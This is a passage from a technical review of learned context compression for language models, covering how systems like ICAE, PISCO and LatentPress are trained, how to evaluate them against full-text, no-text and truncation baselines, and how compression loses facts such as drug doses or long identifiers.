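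The two results are fairly consistent. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on about 87,000 questions with a frozen decoder, so the encoder had to learn from pretraining nearly everything about producing vectors the decoder could read. Louis and colleagues used five times as many questions and trained the decoder too. Pretraining seems worthwhile when task data is scarce or when the memory has to serve many purposes. A system that only answers questions about retrieved passages can probably do without it.

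### What each regime updates

The systems differ most in how many weights they train. "LoRA" in the table stands for low-rank adaptation, which keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it.

| System | Weights updated | Training signal | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | LoRA on the encoder, about 1% of the model | Reconstruction and continuation, then answers | A large text collection, then 240,000 instruction examples |
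| LatentPress | One adapter, 4.2 to 26.2 million parameters | Reconstruction and KL divergence | 1,000 steps on chunks of conversations |
| PISCO | LoRA on the encoder and on the decoder | Answers written by a model with the full text | 453,000 questions |
| LCLMs | Everything, in stages | Continuation and reconstruction, then answers | Nearly 400 billion tokens |

### Training only the encoder

Ge and colleagues add LoRA to the query and value matrices in each layer of ICAE's encoder. In the 7B Llama model, these matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. LoRA adds a pair of thin matrices of width 128 to each one, and each pair has 2 × 4,096 × 128, or about 1.05 million, trainable numbers. With two pairs per layer and 32 layers, the total is 67 million, about 1% of the model's parameters. The embeddings of the appended memory tokens are also trainable.

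Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder learns reconstruction and continuation on the Pile, a large public collection of text. A special marker after the memory signals the decoder to copy. Ge and colleagues added continuation because they expected copying alone to be too simple to produce generally useful vectors. In the second phase, the encoder trains on examples with a context, a request and a response, which Ge and colleagues created with the help of GPT-4. The loss is the same as for continuation, except that the decoder gets the memory and the request and has to predict the response. With the first phase, 64 memory tokens worked about as well as 128 did without it.

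In the continuation results, a frozen decoder also did slightly worse when it received vectors instead of text, even without compression. When the encoder turned 128 tokens into 128 memory tokens, perplexity rose from 9.99 to 10.15. At 4x compression, it rose from 9.01 to 9.50.

Longer texts and higher ratios make the task harder to learn from the start. Dai and colleagues therefore begin with a short warm-up on pieces of 128 tokens, at 4x and with reconstruction only. They then move to pieces of 256 tokens and minimize

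L = λ × L_cont + (1 − λ) × L_rec, with λ = 0.5

A frozen decoder keeps all its abilities because its weights don't change, but it may use the vectors poorly. Dai and colleagues adapted their compressor to several frozen decoders and tested them at 4x compression on the same four datasets. Llama-3-8B scored 61.77, against 66.29 with the full text, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 46.39, against 66.51. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen because the compressor had trained on 5 billion tokens with Llama and only 32 million with Qwen. Still, a compressor that works well with one frozen decoder may need a lot more training to work well with another.

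### Training only an adapter

LatentPress updates even less. Its encoder consists of the decoder's own bottom two layers, copied and frozen, and the only trainable part is a linear adapter after them. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose vectors are 3,584 numbers wide, this is a single square matrix with offsets, or about 12.8 million parameters. Xu and colleagues minimize

L = L_rec + λ × L_KL, with λ = 1

The matrix starts as the identity, so it initially passes its input through unchanged. The system combines the matrix's output with the ordinary token embeddings before averaging. Training therefore starts from memory tokens that are close to averages of embeddings the decoder can already use. On a test of questions about long conversations, accuracy was 0.325 with plain averages of the assistant's token embeddings and 0.476 with the trained adapter, compared with 0.490 for the decoder with the full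 text. The user's turns stayed uncompressed in all three cases, which made the task much easier.

When Xu and colleagues also trained the two borrowed layers, accuracy fell by 0.018 to 0.066, and they suspect overfitting. This is plausible because a thousand steps on chunks of at most 2,048 tokens come to only about 2 million tokens. With so little data, extra trainable weights mostly make it easier for the system to memorize its training set. The result is a good reason to keep the borrowed layers frozen in a small project, but it is weak evidence about training on billions of tokens.

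### Distilling whole answers

PISCO uses distillation as its only training signal. A teacher model gets the question q and the full documents and writes an answer, a₁ to a_r. The compressor and the decoder then learn to produce that same answer from the memory tokens:

L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | q, m, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

For the question "Which drug did she take home?", the teacher might write "She took warfarin home", and the loss covers those four tokens. KL distillation would instead compare the full probabilities at every position. Louis and colleagues chose to train on whole answers because this needs no human-written references and the teacher can write its answers once for many training runs.

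The reference answers in existing question-answering datasets are often only a word or two long. Louis and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such answers weakened a model's ability, learned in pretraining, to find a fact planted in a long text. Short answers provide few tokens to learn from, and they train the decoder to answer in a style that isn't its own.

PISCO compresses each 128-token retrieved passage into 8 memory tokens. Training takes less than 48 hours on a single A100 GPU. On five question-answering datasets, the version built on Mistral-7B averaged 0.68, compared with 0.71 with the full text. With Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged 0.69, and with SOLAR-10.7B, the compressed version averaged 0.74, compared with 0.73 for the full text.

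The encoder and decoder have separate LoRAs. Louis and colleagues tried freezing the decoder in early experiments and concluded that this was unlikely to give satisfying results. They suggest that the decoder has to learn to use the memory differently depending on the question. LoRA is a useful compromise because an operator can switch off the decoder's LoRA for requests without memory tokens and get the original model back. When a prompt mixes memory tokens with plain text, though, the LoRA affects how the decoder processes both.

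Distillation can also teach the compressed model the teacher's mistakes. Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, found that a substantial share of the distilled model's errors matched the teacher's. Their uncompressed Mistral-7B answered about 70% of test questions correctly with five retrieved documents, so there could be many bad examples. They apply KL distillation only to questions that the teacher answers correctly, and use reinforcement learning for the rest. This filter needs a known correct answer for every question, so it loses one advantage of PISCO's method.

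Pretraining and distillation can also be combined. *Enhancing RAG Efficiency with Adaptive Context Compression* (2025) describes a compressor that first learns reconstruction and continuation and then, to preserve the decoder's abilities, learns from the original model's answers.

### Training everything in stages

Li and colleagues wanted a compressor that works for any text and any task. In early experiments, freezing the decoder or using LoRA did substantially worse than training all the weights. Training everything from the first step also did worse, so they unfreeze the parts one after another. The token counts below are for 16x compression and include the tokens processed by both the encoder and the decoder.

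| Stage | Weights updated | Peak learning rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adapter | 0.001 | 38.8 billion |
| 1 | Adapter and encoder | 0.00006 | 77.7 billion |
| 2 | Everything | 0.00006, but 0.00001 for the decoder | 182.5 billion |
| 3 | Everything, on instruction data | 0.00003 | 97.5 billion |

Training is split into stages because the adapter is untrained at first and gives the decoder vectors unlike any it has processed before. The decoder's predictions are poor, and the gradients for both the encoder and the decoder can be very large. If the decoder's weights were trained at this point, these large updates would damage what it has already learned, to fit vectors that will soon change anyway. Stage 0 trains only the adapter, so that it learns to produce vectors the decoder can use. By the time the decoder's weights are trained, the gradients are smaller and steadier. Developers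 of vision-language models use a similar sequence to connect an image encoder to a language model.

The architecture search could do without stages, because its decoders started from random weights and had no abilities to lose.

The low learning rate for the decoder in stage 2 is a compromise too. Li and colleagues tried three values at 16x compression, using bidirectional attention in the encoder. At 0.000001, the decoder's weights barely changed, and the model scored 62.33 on 4,096-token RULER and 66.94 on GSM8K. At 0.000003, the scores were 70.73 and 72.25, and at 0.00001 they were 71.62 and 74.53. All three runs then went through stage 3, where the decoder learns faster, so the comparison probably understates how much a decoder gains from adapting to the vectors. In stage 3, learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005 gave similar results.

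### Mixing compressed spans with plain text

Earlier systems such as ICAE compress the first part of a text and train on the rest, so the memory tokens always come at the start. Li and colleagues instead cut each document into alternating compressed and plain segments, beginning with a compressed one and ending with a plain one. The loss covers only the plain tokens. The decoder learns to use memory tokens in many positions, with plain text before and after them, as they would appear in a long conversation.

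Each document is divided into pairs of segments, one compressed and one plain, and longer documents have more pairs. A document of under 2,048 tokens has one pair, and one of more than 16,384 has four to eight. Every segment has at least 128 tokens. For example, a document of 8,000 tokens has two to four pairs, with 4,000 compressed tokens and 4,000 plain ones. The first compressed segment holds 30% to 40% of the compressed text, or 1,200 to 1,600 tokens, and the last plain segment holds 40% to 50% of the plain text. With three pairs and 16x compression, the decoder gets 250 memory tokens, 6 markers and 4,000 plain tokens for this document.

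In conversations, the regions to compress are chosen separately for each message. Half the time, the whole message is compressed. Otherwise, one to three regions are compressed, usually covering 80% to 100% of the message in total. Messages under 32 tokens are always compressed whole.

Reconstruction examples make up about 17% of the pretraining mixture, measured in the tokens that reach the decoder. They include prose, code and LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical documents, so that the encoder learns to preserve symbols and formatting as well as words. Each source comes with 100 wordings of the request to repeat the text, which keeps the model from tying the skill to one phrase. The rest of the mixture is web text, code, reasoning, long documents and conversations. Li and colleagues expect that continuation alone could teach the encoder to keep fine detail with enough training, and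 they use reconstruction mainly to speed this up.

The final stage uses 21.5 million examples, about a tenth of which are still reconstruction. The encoder compresses the document in questions about long documents. In reasoning problems, it compresses parts of the worked solution and leaves the question as plain text, so that the model learns to continue from its own compressed reasoning. Many public datasets contain answers from outdated models. Li and colleagues replaced a large number of these with answers from newer Qwen3 models so that the decoder would not learn to imitate models weaker than itself.

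### How much the trained decoder forgets

Training a decoder on memory tokens may make it worse at ordinary text. To test this, Li and colleagues gave their trained decoders the full, uncompressed text as normal tokens and compared them with the original Qwen3-4B model.

| Test | Original | 4x decoder | 8x decoder | 16x decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,096 tokens | 94.49 | 94.27 | 92.86 | 93.41 |
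| RULER, 8,192 tokens | 93.44 | 91.55 | 90.73 | 90.98 |
| RULER, 16,384 tokens | 93.53 | 91.54 | 89.46 | 89.10 |
| LongBench (English and code) | 45.30 | 47.13 | 45.98 | 46.91 |

They describe the drift as minimal. That is fair for short texts, but the losses grow with length and reach 4.4 points at 16,384 tokens, which is more than most users would want to give up. One possible cause is that the decoder gets little practice with very long plain text, because half of every training document is compressed and even the longest documents keep only 8,192 plain tokens. The small gains on LongBench may come from the instruction data, which include HotpotQA and TriviaQA, two datasets from which LongBench also takes questions.

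The same models' scores with compression on make it possible to separate the two kinds of loss. For RULER at 16,384 tokens, where the original model scores 93.53, the figures are:

| Ratio | Compression off | Compression on | Lost to changed weights | Lost to compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 91.54 | 90.93 | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| 8x | 89.46 | 85.76 | 4.07 | 3.70 |
| 16x | 89.10 | 67.04 | 4.43 | 22.06 |

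At 4x compression, most of the loss comes from changes to the decoder. A better encoder could recover at most 0.61 points, and more plain text in training might help more. At 16x, the memory tokens are clearly the main problem.

The check uses only tasks in English or code, and most of them involve finding or combining information in a long text. A decoder could become worse at Chinese, or at following formatting instructions, without any change in these scores.

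Early experiments by both Li and colleagues and Louis and colleagues suggest that training the decoder is still the better choice at high compression ratios. The case is weaker at 4x, where Dai and colleagues got within five points of the full-text score with a frozen Llama. A frozen decoder also makes sense when the same model has to serve ordinary requests and retesting it from scratch is impractical.

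### A training procedure

Li and colleagues gave each stage a fixed number of tokens. A team with a smaller budget can use tests to decide when to move on:

1. Test the original decoder before any training. Include the tasks the system is for, with the full text and with no context, and ordinary requests in every language and at every length that users will need. Move on once these scores are stable enough to reveal a drop of a point or two.
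2. Train the adapter alone on documents with alternating compressed and plain segments. Then compare the loss on the plain text when the decoder gets the right memory and when it gets the memory of some other document. If the right memory doesn't clearly help, the decoder isn't using it yet, and the encoder should stay frozen.
3. Unfreeze the encoder and train on continuation with a smaller share of reconstruction. Test both on new texts. Good copying with poor continuation points to too much reconstruction, and fluent continuation with wrong names or numbers points to too little.
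4. Compare the task scores from memory with the full-text scores from step 1. If they are close enough, keep the decoder frozen and go to step 6.
5. Unfreeze the decoder at a much lower learning rate than the encoder's. Li and colleagues used one-sixth. Then switch compression off and repeat all the tests from step 1. If the decoder has become worse, go back to the weights from step 3 and use a lower rate or more long plain text.
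6. Fine-tune on instructions, with answers from a strong model that had the full text, and remove answers known to be wrong. Leave the decoder out of this step if it is still frozen. Before release, run the tests once more with compression on, and with compression off if the decoder has changed.

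## Measuring whether the compressed context still works

A score from memory tokens means little on its own, and how good a compressor looks depends largely on what it is compared with. Evaluating a compressor requires at least three other scores from the same decoder: one with the full text, one with no text, and one with only as much plain text as fits in the positions the memory tokens occupy.

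### Full context and no context

Here is an invented example. A decoder answers 80% of the questions correctly with the full text, 50% with no text and 71% with memory tokens. Since 71 is 89% of 80, one could say that the compressed version keeps 89% of the performance. But an empty memory would already get 63% by that measure. The context is worth 30 points to this decoder, and the memory delivers 21 of them:

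(71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.70

So the memory keeps 70% of the context's benefit. Feldman and Artzi use this formula to compare compressors built on different decoders.

The simple ratio overstates a compressor's benefit most when the decoder can already answer many of the questions without the context. *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares a compressor called Boa with two older ones. At 16x compression, one of the older systems, SAC, scored 64.89 F1 on TriviaQA, which is 78% of the full-text score of 82.92. But the decoder scored 24.91 with no context, so SAC kept only 69% of the benefit of having the full text. On NewsQA, where the no-context score is just 4.63, the two figures are closer, at 61% and 58%.

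The choice of test questions can also reverse a ranking. At 4x compression, Boa kept 96.5% of the benefit on six datasets it had trained on, while SAC kept 88.5%. On six other datasets, Boa kept 85.3% and SAC kept 86.9%.

Comparing a compressed system with full text is fair only if the full-text decoder gets the same training for the task. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) ran two experiments on questions about scientific papers with xRAG, which compresses a passage into a single memory token. The first trained only the adapter and left the decoder unchanged. The compressed system scored 19.98 F1, against 29.57 with the full text and 6.60 with no text, so it kept 58% of the full text's benefit over no text. The second trained the decoder separately for each kind of input. The compressed system then scored 21.21, against 62.54 with the full text and 13.27 with no text,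 so it kept only 16%. Its lead over no text shrank from 13.4 points to 7.9, while the full text's lead grew from 23.0 to 49.3. The full-text decoder had probably learned to write the short answers that the dataset expects.

### Truncation to the same budget

Truncation keeps the most recent part of the text and drops the rest. It needs no encoder, so a compressor is useful only if it works better than truncation.

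Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, 2025) ran this comparison on DeepSeek-OCR, a system that renders text as an image and encodes it in far fewer vectors than the text has tokens. They compressed 1,000-token passages from Wikipedia and trained the decoder to predict the next 1,000 tokens. For truncation, they trained the same decoder with only the end of each passage, as plain text. They also tested both versions on short factual questions about the passages. With the whole passage as text, perplexity was 4.80 and the decoder got 39.8% of the answers exactly right.

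| Positions used | Perplexity, images | Perplexity, truncation | Exact answers, images | Exact answers, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 426 | 5.03 | 4.97 | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 278 | 5.08 | 5.02 | 18.7% | 13.4% |
| 116 | 5.18 | 5.13 | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| 78 | 5.26 | 5.18 | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Lee and colleagues call images and truncation comparable for language modeling, but images were slightly worse at every size. Yet the decoder could reproduce the passages from the image vectors almost perfectly, with a copying perplexity of 1.03 at 426 positions, where 1 is perfect. A small convolutional encoder that worked directly on the token embeddings did better than truncation at language modeling. It reached a perplexity of 4.96 with 252 positions, about what truncation achieved with 426.

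The images did better than truncation on factual questions because the questions covered all parts of the passage equally. With 278 positions, truncation gave the right answer a higher probability only when the answer was in the last fifth of the passage. The next words of an article depend mostly on the words just before them, so methods that keep the recent text score better on perplexity tests. For a document that puts its main points first, it is worth testing a truncated version that keeps the beginning as well.

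### Why a high score can hide a wrong fact

Perplexity is the number e raised to the average loss per token. The continuation loss of 1.47 in the earlier warfarin example corresponds to a perplexity of 4.35, roughly as uncertain as a choice among four or five equally likely words. Three other common metrics compare a finished output with a reference text:

- BLEU measures how many of the output's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.
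- ROUGE measures how much of the reference turns up in the output. For ROUGE-L, the shared sequence of words may have gaps.
- BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words of both texts into vectors, pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities.

Suppose a hospital letter contains the sentence "The patient went home on 5 mg of warfarin a day and should have a blood test next Monday morning", and the decoder reproduces it with 50 mg instead of 5. The dose is now ten times too high, but nineteen of the twenty words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.95 and BLEU is 85.8 out of 100. The correct paraphrase "She was discharged taking warfarin, 5 mg daily, with bloodwork due next Monday morning" gets a ROUGE-L of only 0.29 and a BLEU of 0, because it shares no run of four words with the original. BERTScore would rate the paraphrase higher, but it can also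 treat "5" and "50" as close, since numbers occur in similar contexts.

Perplexity has the same problem. If the decoder gives a probability of 0.9 to every word except the correct dose, "5", and 0.01 to the dose, perplexity on the sentence is 1.39. If the dose also gets 0.9, perplexity is 1.11. Both scores look excellent, but the first decoder will almost never write the correct dose.

All these metrics average over words, but the words that matter most are often few. *CCF* (2025) reports a ROUGE-L of 0.88 for computer code reconstructed at 32x compression. That score is impressive, but the missing part could be comments or numbers the program needs to work. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside compression. Models fine-tuned with a privacy technique often wrote text with lower average perplexity than an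 ordinary fine-tuned model did, but a larger share of the claims in the ordinary model's text held up when checked one by one.

It is better to test directly whether the memory tokens preserve facts. In one test, *Beyond Compressing Everything* hides a seven-digit number among five documents. *When Less is More* uses questions about facts that contradict common knowledge, so the decoder can't answer them from its training.

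The result of even a direct test depends on the scoring rule. Many papers accept an answer if the correct string occurs anywhere in the output. Feldman and Artzi reject this rule because a model could answer any question about a US state by listing all fifty. F1 penalizes extra words, so it is sensitive to answer length. Oh and colleagues tested xRAG on TriviaQA without a document and found that raising the batch size from one question to four lowered F1 from 43.54 to 19.39, with the same weights and prompts. The average answer grew from 11 tokens to 27, possibly because the released code keeps generating until every answer in the batch has reached a stopping point. But the share of outputs that contained a correct answer rose from 51.6% to 57.0%.

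### Zeroing, bypassing and swapping the memory

When a compressor beats the no-context baseline, the gain may not come from the document. Training can teach the adapter to produce a vector that helps with any question, for example by prompting the decoder to answer briefly. Three interventions on a trained system help determine whether the gain comes from the document.

Zeroing replaces every number in the memory with zero. If the score drops, the system relies on having some memory, but the drop doesn't show that the memory held useful facts. Bypassing removes the memory entirely, along with any fixed offset the system would still add to a memory of zeros. A difference between these two results comes from the empty positions or the offset. Swapping gives the decoder another document's memory. It is the most informative of the three tests because the input still looks normal and only the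 content is wrong. If the score hardly changes, the decoder isn't using the content.

Oh and colleagues add a fourth comparison, which takes more work because it requires training a second adapter. This adapter receives the same fixed input for every document, so it can learn anything that helps in general but can't pass on a fact from the current document. The table shows F1 scores on 979 questions about scientific papers, using the frozen decoder from the first experiment above.

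| What the decoder receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| Memory of the right passage | 19.98 |
| Memory of a passage from another paper | 7.09 |
| Memory of other text from the same paper | 4.74 |
| Memory set to zero | 6.82 |
| No memory | 6.60 |
| Output of the adapter trained on a fixed input | 12.54 |
| Full text of the passage | 29.57 |

Zeroing the adapter's output lowered the score by 13.2 points. Doing the same to the adapter with the fixed input lowered it by 5.7 points, though that adapter had never held a fact about any of these papers. So only the remaining 7.4 points are evidence that the content of the passage helped. The fixed input also gets 26% by the formula for the share of benefit kept, which is a good reason not to treat that share as the amount of information preserved. The low score with other text from the same paper indicates that the decoder used more than the paper's general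 topic.

On 11,313 TriviaQA questions, the original xRAG system had an F1 of 19.38 with no document, 24.78 with the memory of a passage meant for another question, and 29.88 with the memory of the right passage. The wrong passages therefore produced about half of the apparent benefit. They didn't clearly change the share of outputs containing a correct answer (56.5%, against 57.0% with no document), so they seem to have affected mainly the form of the answers. The right passages raised that share to 65.7%.

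A system that relies on memory can also do worse than one without it. Oh and colleagues adapted nine systems to predict details from earlier in a generated story, and compared each with a model trained on only the recent text. Zeroing the memory hurt all nine, but four did worse with their memory intact than the model that never had one. For xRAG, the loss was 3.21 with memory and 10.00 with the memory zeroed, against 2.28 for the model trained without it. None of the four did the task well, so the result doesn't show that a compressor that works well can fail this way. ICAE did very well on the stories, with a loss of 0.06 against 2.24. But its memory did harm on repeated words in novels, where zeroing it lowered the loss from 11.60 to 9.27.

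Few researchers run such checks. Oh and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on learned compression. Four zeroed or removed a trained system's memory, two changed the content or order of the source, and none clearly trained a version with a fixed input.

### Prediction, decodability and reasoning

When a compressed system gives a wrong answer, the information may be lost, or it may remain in a form the decoder doesn't use. Liu and Huang (2026) measured these possibilities separately in *SemanticFold*. SemanticFold merges pairs of neighboring vectors inside a frozen language model, without a separate encoder. It does this after the first few layers, so the later layers process fewer positions. The compression is mild, at most 1.9x, but the same measurements would work for memory tokens.

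One study measured language-model fit by the loss on a fixed continuation, and reasoning by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. Decodability was measured with a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to pick out the right answer from the model's final internal vector. At 1.7x compression, Qwen3-1.7B lost 5.2 points of reasoning accuracy, while its loss on the continuation fell by 0.135. The probe's accuracy showed no clear decline. Of 50 questions that the model answered correctly before compression but not after, the probe still found the right answer to 22. This suggests that not all of the errors came from lost content, though it doesn't prove that the model could have used the information.

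A smaller test with 100 questions shows how the scores changed with the ratio:

| Ratio | Reasoning accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 14.56 |
| 1.1x | 40.0% | 11.73 |
| 1.3x | 38.7% | 11.97 |
| 1.5x | 35.7% | 12.39 |
| 1.7x | 30.3% | 12.72 |
| 1.9x | 31.3% | 12.97 |

Perplexity improved because the compressor also contains a small trained network that adjusts every vector. When Liu and Huang used that network without merging anything, the loss on the continuation fell even more, by 0.221. Simply averaging the pairs without the network raised the loss by 0.101. Among the compressed versions, perplexity rose steadily with the compression ratio, so it still reflected some of the damage. It was misleading only when those versions were compared with the original model, which hadn't had the extra training on similar text.

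Closeness to the original model's predictions also did not reliably show whether the compressed context still worked. Leaving the last positions of the prompt unmerged cut the KL divergence, which many compressors minimize in training, from 1.40 to 0.53, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. The accuracy results also vary with the questions. Another small model, SmolLM2, got worse on one set and better on another.

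### A checklist for judging a compressor

Liu and Huang's reasoning test, like many multiple-choice benchmarks, compares the probabilities of a few given answers and never requires the model to write anything. This method is fast and repeatable, but it can't detect output that loops, stops immediately or is in the wrong language. On 50 free-writing prompts at 1.3x, the compressed Qwen3-8B produced mechanically normal text every time, but only 9 of its 16-token outputs were identical to the original model's. Different wording isn't necessarily an error, so someone has to read the text to check whether it is correct. Both kinds of test are worth running, because if the right option gets the highest probability but the written answer is wrong, the decoder has access to the fact but fails to express it.

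What a test measures also depends on which part of the prompt it compresses. In their long-context benchmarks, Li and colleagues compress the document and keep any instructions as plain text. Those scores don't measure whether an instruction would still have any effect if it were compressed.

The test should also include requests unrelated to the document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Cartridges, each a set of keys and values trained for one document. Cartridges preserved the document better than eviction did, but with one loaded, the model did worse at general knowledge and at following instructions. It also attributed unrelated answers to the document more often than with the full text in its cache.

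A test could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, the stopping rule, the batch size and all other generation settings for every condition.
2. Score the full text, no text, truncated text and the memory on the same questions, including questions unlike the training data. Give the full-text and truncation decoders the same training for the task.
3. Swap in the memory of another document. If the score hardly drops, find out why before running anything else.
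4. Add requests unrelated to the document and questions that it doesn't answer.
5. Use enough questions. With 500 prompts, the 5.2-point loss that Liu and Huang measured could have been anything from 0.6 to 9.8 points. To detect a loss of 2 points, they would have needed about 2,600.
6. Report the five qualities below separately, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them.

| Quality | In freely written text | With given answers |
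|---|---|---|
| Content | Check each name, number, negation and relation against the source | Compare the right answer with a near miss, such as 5 mg with 50 mg |
| Language | Count outputs in the required language, and have a fluent reader check a sample | Compare the same answer in the right language and in another |
| Format | Count outputs that a parser accepts and that have every required field | Compare a correctly formatted answer with the same content as loose prose |
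| Fluency | Count loops, garbled characters, immediate stops and unfinished sentences | Measure perplexity on well-written reference answers |
| Instruction-following | Count the checkable requirements met, with the instruction first as plain text and then inside the memory | Compare an answer that obeys the instruction with an equally fluent one that ignores it |

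## How facts and meaning are lost

A decoder can write fluent, well-organized text from memory tokens and still get the content wrong. Suppose a hospital letter contains the sentence "The surgeon asked the nurse to give the patient warfarin in the morning." Patients usually take warfarin in the evening, so the time is unusual. Compression could damage the sentence in three ways:

| Failure | What the decoder writes |
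|---|---|
| Omission | The surgeon asked the nurse to give the patient warfarin. |
| Knowledge overwriting | The surgeon asked the nurse to give the patient warfarin in the evening. |
| Semantic drift | The nurse asked the surgeon to give the patient warfarin in the morning. |

An omission leaves out a detail. Knowledge overwriting replaces a fact in the source with something the model learned in pretraining, in this example the usual time. Semantic drift keeps the topic and most of the words but changes who did what, or what a qualifier applies to. Someone who hasn't read the letter can't tell that any of these sentences is wrong, and the last two errors barely lower scores based on word overlap.

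### Three patterns in what gist tokens lose

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, looked for patterns in such failures. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3 billion tokens to compress its own context. The model processes a text in segments of 2,048 tokens. When it finishes a segment, only the gist tokens stay in the cache, so only the current segment is available in full. Spreading the gist tokens evenly through the text, as the earlier system Activation Beacon does, worked much better than putting them at the end of each segment. The results below all use the even layout.

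| Task | Full text | 4x | 8x | 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Exact recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 |

Question-answering scores fell little, even at 16x compression. The model may have answered some questions from its own knowledge, because the passage questions include TriviaQA and the comparison has no baseline without context. Scores for exact recall, which requires copying items such as ID strings out of a long text, fell by more than half at 4x.

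Deng and colleagues tested what the gist tokens contained by training a separate 8B decoder to reproduce the few words that each one stands for. The decoder got 77.3% of the tokens right at 4x compression, 39.9% at 8x and 19.3% at 16x. They conclude that the gist tokens are the bottleneck. But they trained the decoder for only 2,000 steps, and the gist tokens came from a model that had never been trained to copy text. ICAE, which was trained to do so, reproduced normal text almost perfectly at 4x. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the training than to a hard limit on what the vectors can hold.

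Compression lowers quality most at the start of a segment. Perplexity is about the same at every position when the model has the full text, but with compression it is highest just after a segment boundary and falls as the segment fills up. Deng and colleagues tested the effect on answers by cutting prompts to various lengths. When the length is a multiple of 2,048 tokens, the answer begins exactly at a boundary. In the table, BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks and MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions.

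| Prompt length | Answer begins | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Mid-segment | 49.8 | 57.0 | 31.2 |
| 2,048 | At a boundary | 31.9 | 41.3 | 20.3 |
| 3,072 | Mid-segment | 49.1 | 61.6 | 31.8 |
| 4,096 | At a boundary | 31.8 | 43.8 | 19.7 |

Scores drop by 11 to 18 points from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, even though the longer prompts contain more worked examples. The likely reason is that when a prompt ends at a boundary, the model has presumably just compressed everything, including the question, and has no plain text left. A prompt of 3,072 tokens leaves the last 1,024 readable. If so, keeping the question and the most recent text uncompressed should prevent much of this failure.

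Details that don't fit the rest of the text are also more likely to be lost. Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence into documents about a person, giving that person's "special food" or "special number". In a second version, the sentence was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree", much like a remark about a neighbor's medication in the hospital letter. The table shows how often the model could recall the detail.

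| Inserted detail | 4x | 8x | 16x | 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, same person | 89.8 | 50.7 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| Food, Mr. Tree | 89.6 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Number, same person | 84.5 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Number, Mr. Tree | 84.4 | 59.0 | 20.9 | 16.6 |

At 4x compression the subject makes no difference, so questions about Mr. Tree aren't harder in themselves. The gap is widest at 8x, where the encoder can't keep every detail, and narrows at 32x because the model loses most details of either kind. But the test doesn't distinguish details the encoder failed to store from details the decoder failed to retrieve. The main person's name occurs throughout the documents, which may also make it easier for the decoder to find the right gist tokens.

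Models working from compressed context tend to make mistakes partway through long exact strings. Deng and colleagues asked for a 32-digit identifier from the text. The compressed model got the first 8 digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. Without compression, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% at every length. The much smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 82.6% at every length, so whenever it got the first 8 digits right, it got the rest right too.

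Deng and colleagues attribute errors in copying long strings to the string being spread over several gist tokens, so that the model loses track of the string between them. A simpler explanation, that small independent errors on each digit add up, could fit the results almost as well. If the model copied each digit correctly 97% of the time, it would get 8 digits right 78% of the time, 16 digits 61% of the time and 32 digits 38% of the time. Even one wrong character makes an account number or a web address useless.

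### Two remedies for gist tokens

Deng and colleagues tested two changes to training. One adds a reconstruction loss, weighted at 0.1, for each gist token. A single-layer decoder has to reproduce the words between that gist token and the previous one. The decoder is deliberately weak so that it can't predict the words from language patterns alone, and the gist token has to store the information needed to reproduce them.

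The other remedy gives more weight to tokens that depend on earlier segments. The original, uncompressed model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from the current segment alone:

weight ∝ exp(min(log(p_full / p_segment), γ))

Suppose "morning" has a probability of 0.8 given the full text and 0.1 given only the current segment. It then counts eight times as much as a token that earlier text doesn't help to predict, unless the cap γ is lower. (The paper prints the fraction the other way up, which would do the opposite of what its text describes, so this is probably a misprint.)

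At 4x compression, the reconstruction loss raised exact recall from 40.6 to 62.0, the weighting raised it to 54.3, and both together raised it to 62.1, compared with 93.9 for the full text. At 16x, using both raised exact recall only from 13.8 to 14.9. For prompts of 2,048 tokens, the reconstruction loss raised the BBH score from 41.3 to 47.8, about a third of the way to the mid-segment score. The remedies are worth using at low ratios, but they don't make high ratios safe for exact details.

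Exact recall can also get worse on texts longer than those used in training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, trained a model with 4x compression on 16,000 tokens and tested it on 32,000. They describe the results as good, and question answering held up, but exact recall fell from 62.1 to 34.9. With the full, uncompressed text, it fell only from 93.9 to 88.7.

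### Larger encoders that copy better and preserve less

*When Less is More* reports that larger encoders lose more facts, which it calls the size-fidelity paradox. The study trained encoders from two families, Qwen3 (0.6B to 32B parameters) and LLaMA-3.2 (1B to 90B), to compress 256-token segments into 64, 16 or 4 memory tokens (ratios of 4x, 16x and 64x), for 27 setups in all. The training tasks were reconstruction and continuation. The main experiments all used the same frozen 8B LLaMA model as the decoder.

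The study introduces CoFiBench, a pair of tests that use questions to find errors in the text the decoder reconstructs from the memory.

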